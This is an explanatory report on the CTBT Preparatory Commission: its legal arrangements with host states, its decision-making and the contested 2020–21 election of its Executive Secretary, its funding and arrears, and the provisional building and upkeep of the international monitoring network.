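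The Commission adopted a model agreement in 1998, and Canada signed the first one that October. By mid-2004 there were 29. Progress since then has been slow. At the end of 2025, 50 of the 89 host states had signed an agreement, and 42 of these were in force. Indonesia's was the only one in 2025. Some of the delay is parliamentary. For example, the United Kingdom signed in November 1999, but its agreement took effect only in June 2004. Six host states have told the Commission that they cannot sign until the treaty is in force.

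A station can operate without an agreement. The usual substitute is an exchange of letters, which allowed surveys and construction to start quickly. By April 2004, letters or full agreements covered 322 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories. The letters vary widely, and in some a government expresses little more than willingness to let the Secretariat's staff come and begin work. They may not specify who guards the site, who may enter it or who owns the equipment. In 2001 the working group on budgets and administration concluded that it would be unsound for the Commission to keep paying a certified station's running costs for long without some legal arrangement.

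Problems usually start when equipment breaks and the replacement part reaches a border where customs officers have no exemption to apply. The Secretariat reported in 2012 that such shipments had been held up for several months to more than a year, while the station lost data. Between 1998 and 2010 the Commission paid about $2.9 million in taxes, and its requests for refunds rarely succeeded, so all the members were in effect paying taxes to a few of them. Sometimes the station's operator paid instead. In other cases, staff discarded equipment in the host country because national rules barred its export for repair or because exporting it would have cost too much.

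To get round this, the Secretariat has imported equipment as a donation to the host government and has asked the United Nations Development Programme to help with customs, with mixed results. Even a signed agreement may not solve the problem, since customs officers in many countries need a national law before they can waive a duty. The drafters could have extended paragraph 22 to every signatory. Those countries would still have needed national laws, but the Secretariat would have had a much better starting point than 88 separate negotiations.

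### Powers withheld until entry into force

The Commission may prepare almost everything in the treaty's verification system, but several of the most important powers belong to the permanent organization alone.

- It cannot inspect. Until entry into force there are no parties to request an inspection and no Executive Council to approve one.
- It cannot convene an Executive Council. The Commission's own meeting of all signatories is not a substitute, and under paragraph 11 it may only prepare arrangements for the council's first election.
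- It cannot run the treaty's formal clarification procedure, through which one party can demand an explanation from another. It may only draft the working rules.
- It cannot formally adopt the operating manuals, commission the monitoring network or change the treaty's list of stations. It drafts and recommends, and the first conference of states parties decides.

The treaty's clarification procedure would give suspicious governments an option short of an inspection. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) describes three routes. A party may question another party directly, and that party must answer within 48 hours. It may ask the head of the technical secretariat for any relevant information the organization holds. Or it may ask the Executive Council to obtain an explanation from the other party, which the council must pass on within 96 hours of the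 request. If the requesting party is still not satisfied, it can call for a special meeting of the council, which may recommend further action.

Signatories can still question each other through ordinary diplomacy, but nobody has to answer by a deadline. The United States could not use any of these routes in early 2026, when it accused China of a secret test at Lop Nur. Chalmers and Wingo suggest that nuclear-armed signatories could voluntarily borrow from the procedure, such as by declaring activities at their test sites and inviting visits. They find that this part of the treaty has received much less attention than the monitoring network or inspections. The Commission could work on it now, because the resolution's appendix includes rules for clarification among the Commission's possible tasks.

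In 1996 the signatories might have tried to go further and apply the treaty provisionally. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows negotiating states to do this, for all or part of a treaty, if they agree. The CTBT has no clause providing for it. Carlson judged provisional application of the whole treaty unrealistic because it would need a political consensus among the ratifying states that he did not expect. It would also have been difficult in 1996, because it would have brought in inspectors before national parliaments had approved them.

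### The missing end date

Under paragraph 21, the Commission ends after an event rather than on a fixed date. It could not have ended before the autumn of 1998, because the treaty could not enter into force within two years of its opening for signature. According to Bauer and O'Reilly, the founders expected the wait for entry into force to last only a few years. Carlson writes that no one in 1996 foresaw how long it would be.

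The open-ended term has probably helped the Commission survive. If the founders had given it five years, the members would have had to renew it in November 2001, two years after the United States Senate voted down the treaty. Since the Commission normally decides by consensus, any member could have demanded something in return for agreeing to renew it. Engineers would also have been building stations meant to last for decades for an organization that might close in a few years.

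The Commission has never had to show that its temporary arrangements still make sense. Its members argue about budgets and can order reviews, as they did in 2004 for the structure of the Secretariat. But neither they nor the ratifying states, at their conferences on entry into force, have a scheduled occasion to ask whether the Commission's powers are adequate for a wait of thirty years, or whether its existence has made states more comfortable with waiting. The treaty's parties are to review the treaty ten years after it enters into force, but the Commission has existed for thirty years without an equivalent review.

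The resolution also doesn't cover what happens if the treaty fails. Paragraph 20 provides for transferring the Commission's property and obligations only to the permanent organization. If that organization is never created, the members will have to decide who pays the remaining debts and who keeps the data.

A fixed expiry date would not have put much pressure on the states delaying the treaty. India, Pakistan and North Korea are not members and would lose nothing if the Commission closed. The governments that support the treaty and use the Commission's data would lose the most. A compulsory review every five or ten years would have been a better safeguard, provided the Commission continued unless its members decided otherwise.

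### The drafting choices and their risks

The founders also had to decide whether they needed a new organization. The International Atomic Energy Agency was already in Vienna and had inspectors, but Bauer and O'Reilly note that it had neither the mandate nor the expertise to detect nuclear explosions. The alternatives to the founders' other choices also had faults.

| Question | Choice in 1996 | Fault it risks | Alternative | Fault of the alternative |
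|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | A resolution in force on adoption | Governments treat it as a political promise | An interim treaty | It has to wait for ratifications too |
| Institution | A new, independent body | It must win recognition country by country | A branch of an existing agency | The agency lacks the mandate and skills |
| Membership | Signature alone | States receive the data without ever ratifying | Ratifying states only | Major powers stay outside |
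| Mandate | Broad aims with illustrative tasks | The work drifts away from the treaty | A closed list of tasks | The body cannot respond to new needs |
| Powers | Prepare and monitor, but not inspect | Nobody can follow up a suspicious signal on the ground | Provisional application of the treaty | Reluctant states refuse to sign |
| Duration | Until the first conference of states parties closes | No review ever becomes compulsory | A fixed term | One member can hold up the renewal |

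## Taking decisions and choosing a head

India alone could block the treaty text in the Conference on Disarmament, but the Commission can act despite a single objector. Paragraph 6 of the resolution that the CTBT States Signatories adopted in 1996 asks members to take every decision by consensus, but lets them vote if they cannot agree. They have seldom voted. The main exception was the 2020–2021 contest to head the Secretariat, in which a single vote twice decided the outcome.

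### From consensus to a vote

When an issue comes up for a vote, the chair must defer the vote for 24 hours and use the time to seek agreement. If members still disagree, they vote. A simple majority decides questions of procedure, and two thirds decide matters of substance. If members disagree about which kind a question is, they treat it as one of substance unless two thirds decide otherwise. This prevents a bare majority from deciding a matter of substance by calling it procedural.

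Each member has one vote, however much it pays. Under the CTBTO's *Rules of Procedure* (2010), only votes for and against count towards the majority, so a state that dislikes a proposal can let it through by abstaining. In October 2020, a decision passed with 52 votes for and 20 against, in a body of 184 members.

The Commission meets in private, and much of what outsiders know about its votes comes from what diplomats tell reporters. PassBlue's *Bickering at the Nuclear Test-Ban Organization Reflects Global Hardening* (2020) described that October vote as the first controversial decision by a two-thirds majority in 24 years. Members had also voted on candidates for Executive Secretary in 2013, but they eventually agreed on one.

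### Who prepares the decisions

The plenary, in which every member sits, normally holds two sessions a year. Working Group A handles budgets and administration, and Working Group B handles verification. A smaller Advisory Group of financial experts reports to the plenary through Working Group A. In 2025 the Advisory Group met in May and September, Working Group A met a few weeks after each of those meetings, and the plenary met in June and November. Working Group B needs more time, so it met for well over a week in February and again from late August.

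Both working groups are open to all members, so a government that might object in the plenary can object months earlier, while there is still time to change the proposal. But without the treaty's Executive Council, the Commission has no small governing board that could settle a dispute for all members.

The chair of the plenary rotates among six regions. The first chair had a six-month term, and the term is now a year. Raimonds Oškalns of Latvia holds the post for 2026.

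### The first session, November 1996

More than a hundred states met in New York on 20 November 1996 and gave themselves three days to set up the Secretariat. Nobody opposed Wolfgang Hoffmann as its head, and the proposed budget for the first four months was under $4 million. The states suspended the session on 22 November without approving either the appointment or the budget.

Johnson (1996), in *First Preparatory Commission Meeting of the CTBTO*, traces the failure to a dispute over the jobs just below Hoffmann's. The plan had five divisions, and governments had already bid to lead them: the United States for administration, Japan for legal affairs, Russia for on-site inspections, Egypt for the data centre and Mexico for the monitoring network. Russia and France wanted the members to confirm each country's senior posts at once, and Russia would not approve Hoffmann or the budget until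 they did. Brazil and others objected to rubber-stamping deals that powerful states had made in private.

The chair, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, eventually found a compromise that Russia and Brazil grudgingly accepted. Iran's delegation, which had no instructions to approve it, blocked it and argued for six divisions so that each region could lead one.

The official press release, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *First CTBTO Preparatory Commission meeting* (1996), gave lack of time as the reason, which was partly true. No member has a veto under paragraph 6, although Johnson calls Iran's objection one. The other members could have outvoted Iran if they had been willing to and the session had lasted another day to allow for the 24-hour deferral. A state that objects on the last day can therefore delay a decision until the next meeting.

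The members did adopt provisional rules and the headquarters agreement with Austria. They planned to resume in Geneva from 3 to 11 March 1997, which gave Selebi and Hoffmann three months to consult governments about the posts. The Secretariat opened in Vienna on 17 March with Hoffmann in charge. The quarrel had delayed the Commission by a few months. The Secretariat still has five main divisions, for the same five areas of work, so Iran's demand for a sixth evidently failed.

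### Four Executive Secretaries

Hoffmann served two terms, until 2005, and Tibor Tóth of Hungary then served two, until 2013. The next election had two candidates, Alfredo Labbé of Chile and Lassina Zerbo, a geophysicist from Burkina Faso who had joined the Secretariat in 2004 to run the data centre. Rauf (2021) recalls in *Stop Muddying The Waters On The Appointment Of The CTBTO Executive Secretary* that Labbé withdrew when he fell behind in the voting, and the members then appointed Zerbo by acclamation. Robert Floyd of Australia succeeded Zerbo in August 2021, after a much harder contest.

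### The question of a third term

Zerbo's second term was due to end on 31 July 2021. In June 2020 the Commission's chair, Faouzia Mebarki of Algeria, asked whether he would be available for a third, and he replied that he would be if the members wished. *CTBTO Begins Leadership Selection Process* (Kimball 2020) reports that some delegations feared an attempt to avoid an open contest.

Nothing in the rules prevented Zerbo from serving a third term. Neither the founding resolution nor the rules of procedure even specify how long a term lasts, which Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, attributes to sloppy drafting. The treaty does limit the head of the future permanent organization to two four-year terms, and Rauf argues that signatories must honour the treaty before it enters into force. That overstates their duty, which is only to avoid defeating the treaty's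 object and purpose, and a third term would hardly have done that. Past practice was a better argument against a third term, because Zerbo's two predecessors had each stepped down after eight years and most heads of international organizations do the same.

Opponents of a third term for Zerbo included Australia, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States. Russia called it the "most painless" choice, and other supporters wanted continuity during the pandemic. African states backed Zerbo as a group, though according to Rauf many favored a two-term limit in principle. In September 2020 Australia nominated Floyd, who ran its nuclear safeguards office. He argued that a new head would renew the organization, and that it had never had one from the Indo-Pacific.

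### Who could vote

Members that fall too far behind with their contributions lose their vote, unless the others accept that the reasons were beyond their control. In July 2020, 73 members had lost their vote, more than usual because of the pandemic. Many were developing countries, so restoring their votes seemed likely to help Zerbo. China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, had argued in June that the election would be legitimate only if all signatories took part. Other governments, mostly European, countered that letting states vote without paying would set a bad precedent.

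The members suspended their June session over this and reconvened three times in July. They agreed that states should pay by 15 September or apply for an exception, and then argued about the exceptions. *CTBTO Clears Path for Leadership Decision* (Kimball, 2020) reports 29 applicants, while PassBlue counted 25.

Three proposals went to a vote in October. The African Group wanted to restore the votes of all the applicants. Russia proposed a list of 15, including states that had agreed a payment plan. Canada proposed a list of nine, the only proposal to win a two-thirds majority. The United States strongly opposed Russia's list, apparently because it included Iran, but France and Germany voted for it. Russia's ambassador, Mikhail Ulyanov, called the result "politically motivated" and then said it was time to move on to the candidates.

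The dispute also encouraged states to pay. By mid-September, 79 members had paid their 2020 contributions in full, and by the end of the year 101 had, according to the CTBTO's annual report for 2020 (CTBTO 2022). The number of states entitled to vote rose from 123 in October to 141 in December.

### The ballots

A lockdown in Vienna delayed the election of the Executive Secretary from November to December. When members cannot agree on a candidate, they first hold a secret ballot to find the leading one. They then vote for or against that candidate, who needs a two-thirds majority to win. If the candidate falls short, they vote on the runner-up, who needs the same majority.

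Floyd led in every round. Kimball (2021), in *States Fail to Agree on CTBTO Leader*, reports that the decisive round gave him 91 votes to 46, with 3 abstentions. Abstentions didn't count, so he needed two thirds of 137 votes, which rounds up to 92, and he fell one short. If one of the states that voted against him had abstained, 91 would have been enough. Rauf adds that the threshold had just risen from 91 to 92 because a state that owed a few hundred dollars paid before the last two rounds. The vote on Zerbo was 57 to 78. Kimball calls Floyd's vote the fifth round and Rauf counts six in all, which fits if the sixth was the vote on Zerbo.

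The members had to start again with new nominations. Australia put Floyd forward in January 2021, and Zerbo remained a candidate. Under a new chair, Ivo Šrámek of the Czech Republic, the members agreed by consensus on 26 March that every state that had voted in December could vote again, together with new signatories and states that had since paid. This spared them another dispute over arrears in the new financial year.

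The delegations disagreed over when to vote. Šrámek planned voting rounds for 17, 21 and 27 May so that delegations could consult their capitals in between. The African Group, Cuba, Iran, Russia and Venezuela wanted the rounds held on consecutive days and asked for a plenary meeting to decide the matter. Šrámek declined to call one because there was no consensus for it. Nauru, which has no embassy in Vienna and votes through a proxy, supported his schedule because its proxy would need time to get new instructions.

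Voting began on 17 May and reached its fifth round three days later, closer to the timetable Šrámek's critics had wanted. Floyd won by 96 votes to 48, exactly two thirds (Kimball, 2021, *States Finally Settle on Next Leader for CTBTO*), so one more vote against him would have meant another failure.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020: restore votes to all applicants | 35 | 42 | 12 | 52 | Failed |
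| October 2020: Russia's list of 15 | 43 | 42 | 14 | 57 | Failed |
| October 2020: Canada's list of nine | 52 | 20 | 16 | 48 | Passed |
| December 2020: appoint Floyd | 91 | 46 | 3 | 92 | Failed |
| December 2020: appoint Zerbo | 57 | 78 | 6 | 90 | Failed |
| May 2021: appoint Floyd | 96 | 48 | 2 | 96 | Passed |

Rauf also wrote that there was "some evidence" that Secretariat staff had campaigned for Zerbo, in breach of staff regulations, but he did not describe the evidence. He opposed a third term, and his article appeared the day before the May voting began.

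### What changed afterwards, and who comes next

The March 2021 decision on voting rights applied only to that election. In 2020 the Commission had appointed several ambassadors as facilitators to find common ground. One dealt with when members may hold an unscheduled session, which was part of the quarrel with Šrámek the following May. Two others dealt with the Commission's working methods in general. Floyd's victory followed the two-term custom but did not make it a rule.

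The personal rivalry ended quickly. In June 2021 Zerbo received the title of Executive Secretary Emeritus and predicted that Floyd would be "a perfect Executive Secretary" (CTBTO, 2021). The members reappointed Floyd on 11 November 2024, this time by acclamation (Permanent Mission of Italy in Vienna, *CTBTO*, 2024). His second term runs from 1 August 2025 to the end of July 2029.

If the Commission follows the same schedule as it did for Floyd's reappointment, it will choose the next head in late 2028. Floyd's remarks in 2020 about renewal would make it hard for him to seek a third term. He also argued for rotating the post among the regions. On that basis, Latin America and the combined region of the Middle East and South Asia would have the strongest claims, since neither has yet provided an Executive Secretary.

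### Equal seats for states that have not ratified

Iran and the United States have not ratified the treaty, but they vote on budgets and appointments on the same terms as states that have. So Iran could hold up the first session, and the United States could help defeat Russia's list in 2020. A state that has not signed may attend as an observer if the treaty places a monitoring station on its territory, but it pays its own costs and takes no part in decisions.

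The founding resolution's only penalty is the loss of a vote for not paying contributions. It has no procedure for suspending or expelling a member over its conduct, so governments that wanted to punish Russia for invading Ukraine in 2022 had no rule for removing it from the Commission. Members can more easily deny a country an elected post, because a candidate needs their support.

Regional groups recommend the vice-chairs and take turns providing the chair. In 1996 the group for the Middle East and South Asia struggled to meet because some of its members would not accept Israel, and Bangladesh had to coordinate it. None of the five vice-chairs elected that November came from the region. The rules now provide for six vice-chairs, one from each region, but the CTBTO's annual report for 2025 lists only four for 2026, again with none from the Middle East and South Asia, and none from Latin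 America and the Caribbean. The report does not explain why, and Israel's membership would not explain the missing Latin American vice-chair.

### When consensus turns into a veto

One warning sign is a state that withholds agreement on something it accepts in order to win something else, as Russia did with Hoffmann's appointment. Another is a session that runs over, like the June 2020 session, which needed eight extra days spread from July to October. A third is unfilled posts. During 2020 the members put off choosing a chair for Working Group B, and an acting chair ran Working Group A's autumn meeting.

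Some of this happened again in 2025. On 12 May the members resumed their November 2024 session for a day, and a new vice-chair of Working Group A began his term. On 7 November they added a day to the June session, and the chair of the Advisory Group began a three-year term. The members therefore probably used the extra days, at least in part, to settle appointments that the regular sessions had left open. In October two vice-chairs ran Working Group A's meeting in place of a chair.

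These delays affected posts rather than policy, and the members still approved the budget for 2026 and 2027 before the end of the year. Delaying a budget into the new year would be much more serious, because the Secretariat has to maintain stations and pay staff.

The members can always end a deadlock by voting, but the losers may resent it. Diplomats told Kimball that bad feeling over the October 2020 vote had affected the ballots that December. The resentment does not seem to have lasted, since four years later nobody forced a vote on Floyd's second term.

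## Paying for a body whose treaty is not in force

The scientists' trials before 1996 depended on whatever national governments chose to spend. Paragraph 5 of the resolution that the CTBT States Signatories adopted gave the Commission more reliable funding by charging every signatory a share of its costs each year. Every member has one vote, but a year's membership costs the United States about $31 million and Tonga about $1,400. The Commission's costs include building and provisionally running the monitoring network and data centre, so governments have been paying for most of a verification system for three decades, although the treaty does not yet bind any of them.

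### How to work out a signatory's share

The United Nations scale of assessments sets the percentage of the UN's regular budget that each member state pays. The General Assembly revises it every three years, mainly according to national income, with discounts for poorer countries. No state pays more than 22% or less than 0.001%. The Commission starts from this scale and adjusts it for differences in membership and for the date each state signed the treaty.

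Eight UN members have not signed the treaty: Bhutan, India, Mauritius, North Korea, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan and Syria. Together they account for about 2.5% of the scale for 2025–2027, nearly all of it from India and Saudi Arabia. The Cook Islands, the Holy See and Niue have signed the treaty without being UN members, but their shares are tiny. The signatories' percentages therefore add up to about 97.5, and each has to rise slightly to bring the total back to 100:

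share = the state's UN rate ÷ the sum of all signatories' UN rates

A UN rate of 2.04%, for example, becomes 2.04 ÷ 97.5, or about 2.09%. The state pays that share of both parts of the budget, one in dollars and one in euros. The table shows estimated bills for 2026, assuming the adjustment raises every rate in the same proportion.

| | UN rate | Share of the Commission's budget | Dollar part | Euro part |
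|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 22.6% | $18.2 million | €13.2 million |
| Australia | 2.04% | 2.09% | $1.7 million | €1.2 million |
| Tonga (full year) | 0.001% | 0.00103% | $827 | €602 |

Tonga's bill for its first year should be smaller still, because of the adjustment for the date of signature.

China's UN rate is about 20%, so China and the United States together owe about 43% of the Commission's budget, and neither has ratified the treaty. Japan, the next largest payer, owes about 7%. If a large payer left, the formula would divide its share among the remaining members. But when a large payer remains a member and does not pay, the other members' bills stay the same and the Commission has a shortfall.

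### The penalty for not paying

A member that still owes any part of its bill, however small, 365 days after receiving it loses its vote in the Commission until it pays in full. The UN Charter is more lenient, since a state loses its vote in the General Assembly only when its arrears reach two years' contributions. The other Commission members can excuse a member that failed to pay for reasons beyond its control, as they did for nine states in October 2020.

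In most years this penalty has little effect on a debtor, because the members hardly ever vote. The debtor keeps its seat, so it can still speak and object when the others seek consensus. Late payments carry no interest under the resolution. A government could pay eleven months late every year without breaking the 365-day rule, although the Secretariat has to pay its staff every month.

The rule matters most before a contested election, and it works best on states with small contributions, which can recover their votes by paying a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. Many of them did so in the autumn of 2020. The United States would have to pay millions of dollars to recover its one vote.

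The Commission also relies on embarrassment to get states to pay. At least once a week, it updates the *Status of Assessed Contributions*, a public list of which states have paid. The list gives names but no amounts, so a state that owes a thousand dollars looks the same as one that owes ten million.

### A frozen budget in two currencies

The Commission's 2025 budget was $81,495,700 plus €57,813,100, according to the CTBTO's annual report. That is more than ten times the annual rate of the first budget proposal in November 1996, when the Commission had no stations of its own.

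The Commission bills its members in both dollars and euros because it is based in Vienna and has large costs in euros. If it billed only in dollars and drew up its budget when a euro cost $1, a rise to $1.10 would add almost $5.9 million to the cost of the €58.7 million in the 2026 budget, and the Secretariat would have to find the difference. Billing partly in euros leaves that risk to the members, whose treasuries must buy the euros at the going rate.

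The official 2026 budget is $139,308,800, calculated at the budget rate of one dollar to the euro. At $1.10 to the euro, it would be about $145 million.

In November 2025 the members agreed to keep the 2026 budget at the 2025 total. This is zero nominal growth, so the budget does not rise even to cover inflation. Under zero real growth, it would rise with prices and keep its purchasing power. The agreement evidently took some work, since the Philippine government's notice, *Philippines Lauded for Its Leadership in Passing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (2025), credits it to Philippine diplomacy. The Philippine ambassador, Evangelina Bernas, chaired the working group on budgets.

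The proposed budget for 2027 is also $139.3 million. The Group of 77 and China told that working group that the proposal assumes average price rises of 2.2% (G-77 (2026)). At that rate, a frozen budget buys about $3 million less after one year and almost $6 million less after two. Salaries and contracts still have to be paid, so the easiest way to save money is to put off replacing equipment. The EU (2026) warned in May that the freeze would add to the network's "technical debt", the backlog of work that becomes riskier the longer it is delayed.

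### The missing $22 million

By the end of 2025, the Commission had collected 84.3% of the dollar contributions and 83.5% of the euro contributions due for that year, down from 95.4% and 93.4% a year earlier. Assuming members were billed for the whole budget, about $12.8 million and €9.5 million were still unpaid for 2025, or $22.3 million in total at the budget's exchange rate.

By that date, 104 of the 187 signatories had paid in full, and the CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2025) lists another 20 that had paid in part. The other 63, including Chile, Colombia, Iran, Nigeria and Venezuela, had apparently paid nothing for the year.

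Even so, the United States probably owed more than $15 million of the missing $22.3 million, which would be about half its bill for the year. It was one of the 20 states that had paid in part, while the ten next-largest payers, from China and Japan down to Russia and Australia, had all paid in full. Mexico, probably the second-largest debtor, had paid part of a bill of only about $1.6 million. Many of the 63 owed a few thousand dollars each.

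The external auditor gave the 2025 accounts a clean opinion, so there is no sign that bad bookkeeping caused the shortage. The Secretariat also did not overspend its main fund, which ended the year with $5.3 million, or 4.1%, unused. But an approved budget only permits the Secretariat to spend money and does not supply the cash.

The EU reported in May 2026 that collection had improved slightly since December, but in late August the G-77 (2026) said that the Commission was in a "liquidity crisis" and that the Secretariat had begun taking measures to deal with it. Japan, Germany, France, Italy and Canada had paid their 2026 bills in full by then. China had not paid its bill of about $29 million in full, according to the CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026). It had paid in full by the end of 2025 and may pay late in the year again, as the rules allow. Even so, late payment by the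 second-largest contributor is a problem for a body already short of cash.

Some governments have regarded the Commission's founding resolution as no more than a political promise, while the EU (2026) urged states in June to honour their "legal obligations" by paying on time. But even a treaty in force does not guarantee payment. The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997, and the United States is a party. In *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, Deutsch (2026) reported in November that the convention's organization in The Hague was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of American arrears, and might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. That is a larger share than the test-ban Commission was missing at the end of 2025. Both bodies use a scale that charges one country more than a fifth of the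 budget.

### Reserves and surrendered surpluses

The Commission spent about $158 million in 2025, well above its budget for the year. Of this, $23.5 million came from the Capital Investment Fund, which pays for long-lasting equipment, and $11.9 million from other funds that run over several years. Setting money aside makes sense because the monitoring stations the Commission builds can take years to finish, and the bills do not arrive evenly.

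The Commission normally returns unspent money to its members. The budgets for 2022 and 2023 left a surplus of $26.1 million, and members agreed to give up $12.4 million of it. About $9.9 million of that went to maintaining the monitoring network, $2.3 million to training and similar support for signatories, and the small remainder to other activities.

The surplus helped the Commission manage with a frozen budget in 2026, but it can be spent only once, and the network will need upkeep every year. A similar surplus is less likely while so many contributions are unpaid. One could appear later if the debtors pay, but the Secretariat may have cancelled the work by then.

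### Gifts and what donors choose to pay for

The resolution also allows voluntary contributions. The European Union, which is not a signatory, has given more than €36 million since 2006. That averages about €1.8 million a year, a little over 1% of the Commission's present budget. The EU's member states pay their assessed contributions separately.

Much of this money covers costs that the regular budget does not. For example, host countries are responsible for running and maintaining auxiliary seismic stations, many of which are in remote parts of developing countries. In 2025 Italy and the EU paid for work in Indonesia that restored data from two of these stations, as the CTBTO's *Voluntary Contributions* (2025) describes. Indonesian institutions use the same data for tsunami warnings. The Commission also installed computer systems in eight countries, including Bangladesh, Jamaica and Yemen,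 so that their national centres could receive data from the network.

Other donors contributed equipment or staff. Norway's NORSAR donated software that checks how well seismic stations are working. France's atomic energy commission lent a detector for radioactive xenon gas. Canada promised gamma-ray imagers for the 2026 inspection exercise in Namibia, and South Korea helped with its transport costs. China paid for a research fellowship. Australia, France, Russia and South Korea supplied experts or junior staff.

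The members decide together how the Secretariat spends assessed contributions, but a donor can choose the project its gift will fund. Gifts can therefore move some control over the programme from the members as a whole to the governments that can afford to give. The United States appears among the Commission's donors for 2025, although it had not paid its assessed contribution in full.

Donated equipment may also bring a commercial advantage. The Secretariat uses the French detector to train its staff and station operators before the model goes into wider use, so they will already know it when stations need new detectors. Staff paid by their own governments raise a concern about representation, because they come mostly from governments with money to spare, and the G-77 has long complained that developing countries have too few people in the Secretariat.

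Donations so far look too small to give donors much control over the Commission. Several of the projects they fund help countries that could not otherwise use the data. The EU, for instance, pays for specialists from developing countries to attend the working group on verification, which gives those countries a better chance of influencing decisions.

The G-77's main objection is that gifts are unreliable. It wants the regular budget to pay for training, so that courses do not depend on donors renewing their grants. When members were settling the frozen budget in November 2025, the G-77 insisted in its *G 77 and China statement 65th Session PrepCom* (2025) that proposed cuts, including cuts to travel, must not harm this work. Its concern is reasonable, because a course that brings people to Vienna from twenty countries needs money for travel.

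### The dispute over 2027

The members approved a two-year budget in 2025 and were due to update the second year during 2026. The Secretariat's first draft of the update put 79.6% of the money, about $111 million, into verification. The EU supported the draft in May, but the working group on budgets asked for a new version. In June, the EU said it still hoped for an early consensus.

The freeze makes old differences harder to settle. The EU gives priority to maintaining the monitoring network. The G-77 wants a balance among the network, the data centre and preparations for on-site inspections, with training in all three. It has repeatedly reminded the other members that the network is still "provisional and testing in nature", which is the narrow, cheaper reading of the founding resolution.

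The G-77's requests are hard to combine. The *Statement of the Group of 77 and China during the 66th Session* (2026) asked the Secretariat to keep increases for inflation as small as possible, hold real growth at zero "where feasible", and provide enough money for training in the regular budget. If the Secretariat meets the first request and protects training, it has to save elsewhere, and the network is by far the largest thing it maintains.

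The Secretariat presented a revised update in July. The EU (2026) supported it in late August and said it was open to discussing savings in every part of the verification system, as long as the network kept its priority. The CTBTO's *Schedule of Sessions* listed two more regular meetings where members could reach agreement before the new year, the budget group's on 19–21 October and the plenary on 25–27 November.

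## Building and running the monitoring network provisionally

When the Secretariat opened in March 1997, none of the 321 planned monitoring stations was certified, and by the end of 2025, 293 were. Although the network is unfinished, the work has gradually shifted from building stations to repairing and replacing them.

The network has four kinds of station: seismic, infrasound, hydroacoustic and radionuclide. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactivity. Six of the hydroacoustic stations use underwater microphones called hydrophones, and the other five use seismometers on shore.

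### From coordinates to a working station

The treaty lists coordinates for nearly every station, but engineers must survey the site to determine exactly where the equipment can go. The host state must approve the work through a facility agreement or an exchange of letters. The Secretariat then generally chooses a contractor by international tender to design and install the station, according to CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*.

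Some governments have built stations themselves under a system called reduced assessment. The government pays for the work and deducts the cost from its contribution to the Commission in the year after the station is certified. France's atomic energy commission built infrasound stations in Côte d'Ivoire and Mongolia this way, according to the CTBTO. Governments have a good reason to finish the stations because they recover no money until the stations are certified.

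To be certified, a station must meet the technical specifications for its equipment, infrastructure and settings, and deliver its data to Vienna on time. The station digitally signs its data so that the data centre can verify their authenticity, and devices on the equipment enclosures reveal tampering. These precautions matter because a local institution runs the station under a contract with the Commission, and that institution's own government might come under suspicion.

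The first stations passed certification in 2000, and keeping stations working has since become a large job. The CTBTO's annual report for 2025 records maintenance or technical support at more than 130 stations that year and 350 shipments to 63 host countries. The Secretariat also made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had stopped working properly or were likely to. If new equipment significantly affects a station's measurements or data supply, the Secretariat reviews the station's certification, a step called revalidation.

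Auxiliary seismic stations, whose hosts pay for their upkeep, are a weak point. A station that belongs to a larger earthquake network can share that network's technicians and spare parts, but many stations in developing countries have no such support.

Replacing equipment on land is fairly cheap. The Commission completed 13 replacement projects at certified facilities in 2025 and had another 49 under way. If all the $23.5 million it spent that year from its fund for long-lasting equipment had gone to these 62 projects, the average would have been about $380,000 each, far less than a hydroacoustic station costs.

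### The broken cable at Diego Garcia

A tsunami destroyed the hydroacoustic station on Chile's Robinson Crusoe Island in 2010. Rebuilding it took four years and cost more than $20 million, according to CTBTO's *Welcome back HA03*. Another station, in the Crozet Islands in the southern Indian Ocean, took nearly twenty years to complete. The United States pledged up to $25.5 million towards its reconstruction, according to CTBTO's *Large voluntary contribution by the United States*.

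The station at Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, dates from 2000. It has two groups of three hydrophones, one north of the island and one south. In March 2014, the month the Chilean station began sending data again, the northern cable broke 189 kilometres from shore, at a depth of more than 1.5 kilometres. The southern group kept working, but the northern one lost power and sent no data for twelve years.

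In early 2017 a US Navy ship surveyed the seabed to help engineers decide whether to repair the cable or replace it (Turfitt 2017, *Naval Oceanography Assists International Monitoring System*). CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* describes the repair, which took place in 2026. A specialized ship lowered a grapnel that could catch the cable, cut it and hold on to one end. The crew first raised the end leading to the hydrophones and connected it to test equipment on board. The hydrophones still worked, so the technicians spliced in a new section of cable, and on 17 June the shore team received the first signals.

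The mission took a little over a month, including travel and testing, so most of the twelve years evidently went on studies, planning and raising money. The main donors were the United States and the United Kingdom, which have a military base on the island, with help from Denmark, Finland, Israel and Slovakia. A remote station of less interest to rich governments might have had to wait longer.

### The count since 1997 and the 28 missing stations

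The Commission often counts its 321 stations and 16 laboratories together as 337 facilities. It certified 36 of them in 2003, according to CTBTO's *International Monitoring System station certifications in 2003* (2008). *Sustainment of the International Monitoring System* (2025), by Xyoli Pérez Campos, who directs the Secretariat's monitoring division, shows that installation continued quickly for another decade. The status map in CTBTO's *International Monitoring System* (2019) shows that little was left to install by then.

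| Date | Installed facilities, including certified ones | Certified facilities |
|---|---|---|
| March 1997 | – | 0 |
| End of 2002 | – | 47 |
| End of 2003 | – | 83 |
| October 2006 | 180 | – |
| May 2009 | 252 | – |
| February 2013 | 286 | – |
| September 2017 | 304 | – |
| March 2019 | 306 | 297 |
| End of 2020 | – | 302 |
| End of 2025 | at least 315 | 307 (293 stations and 14 laboratories) |

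The Commission added only five certified facilities between the end of 2020 and the end of 2025. At that rate, certifying the remaining 28 stations and two laboratories would take thirty years. *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities* describes the last facilities as the hardest, logistically and politically.

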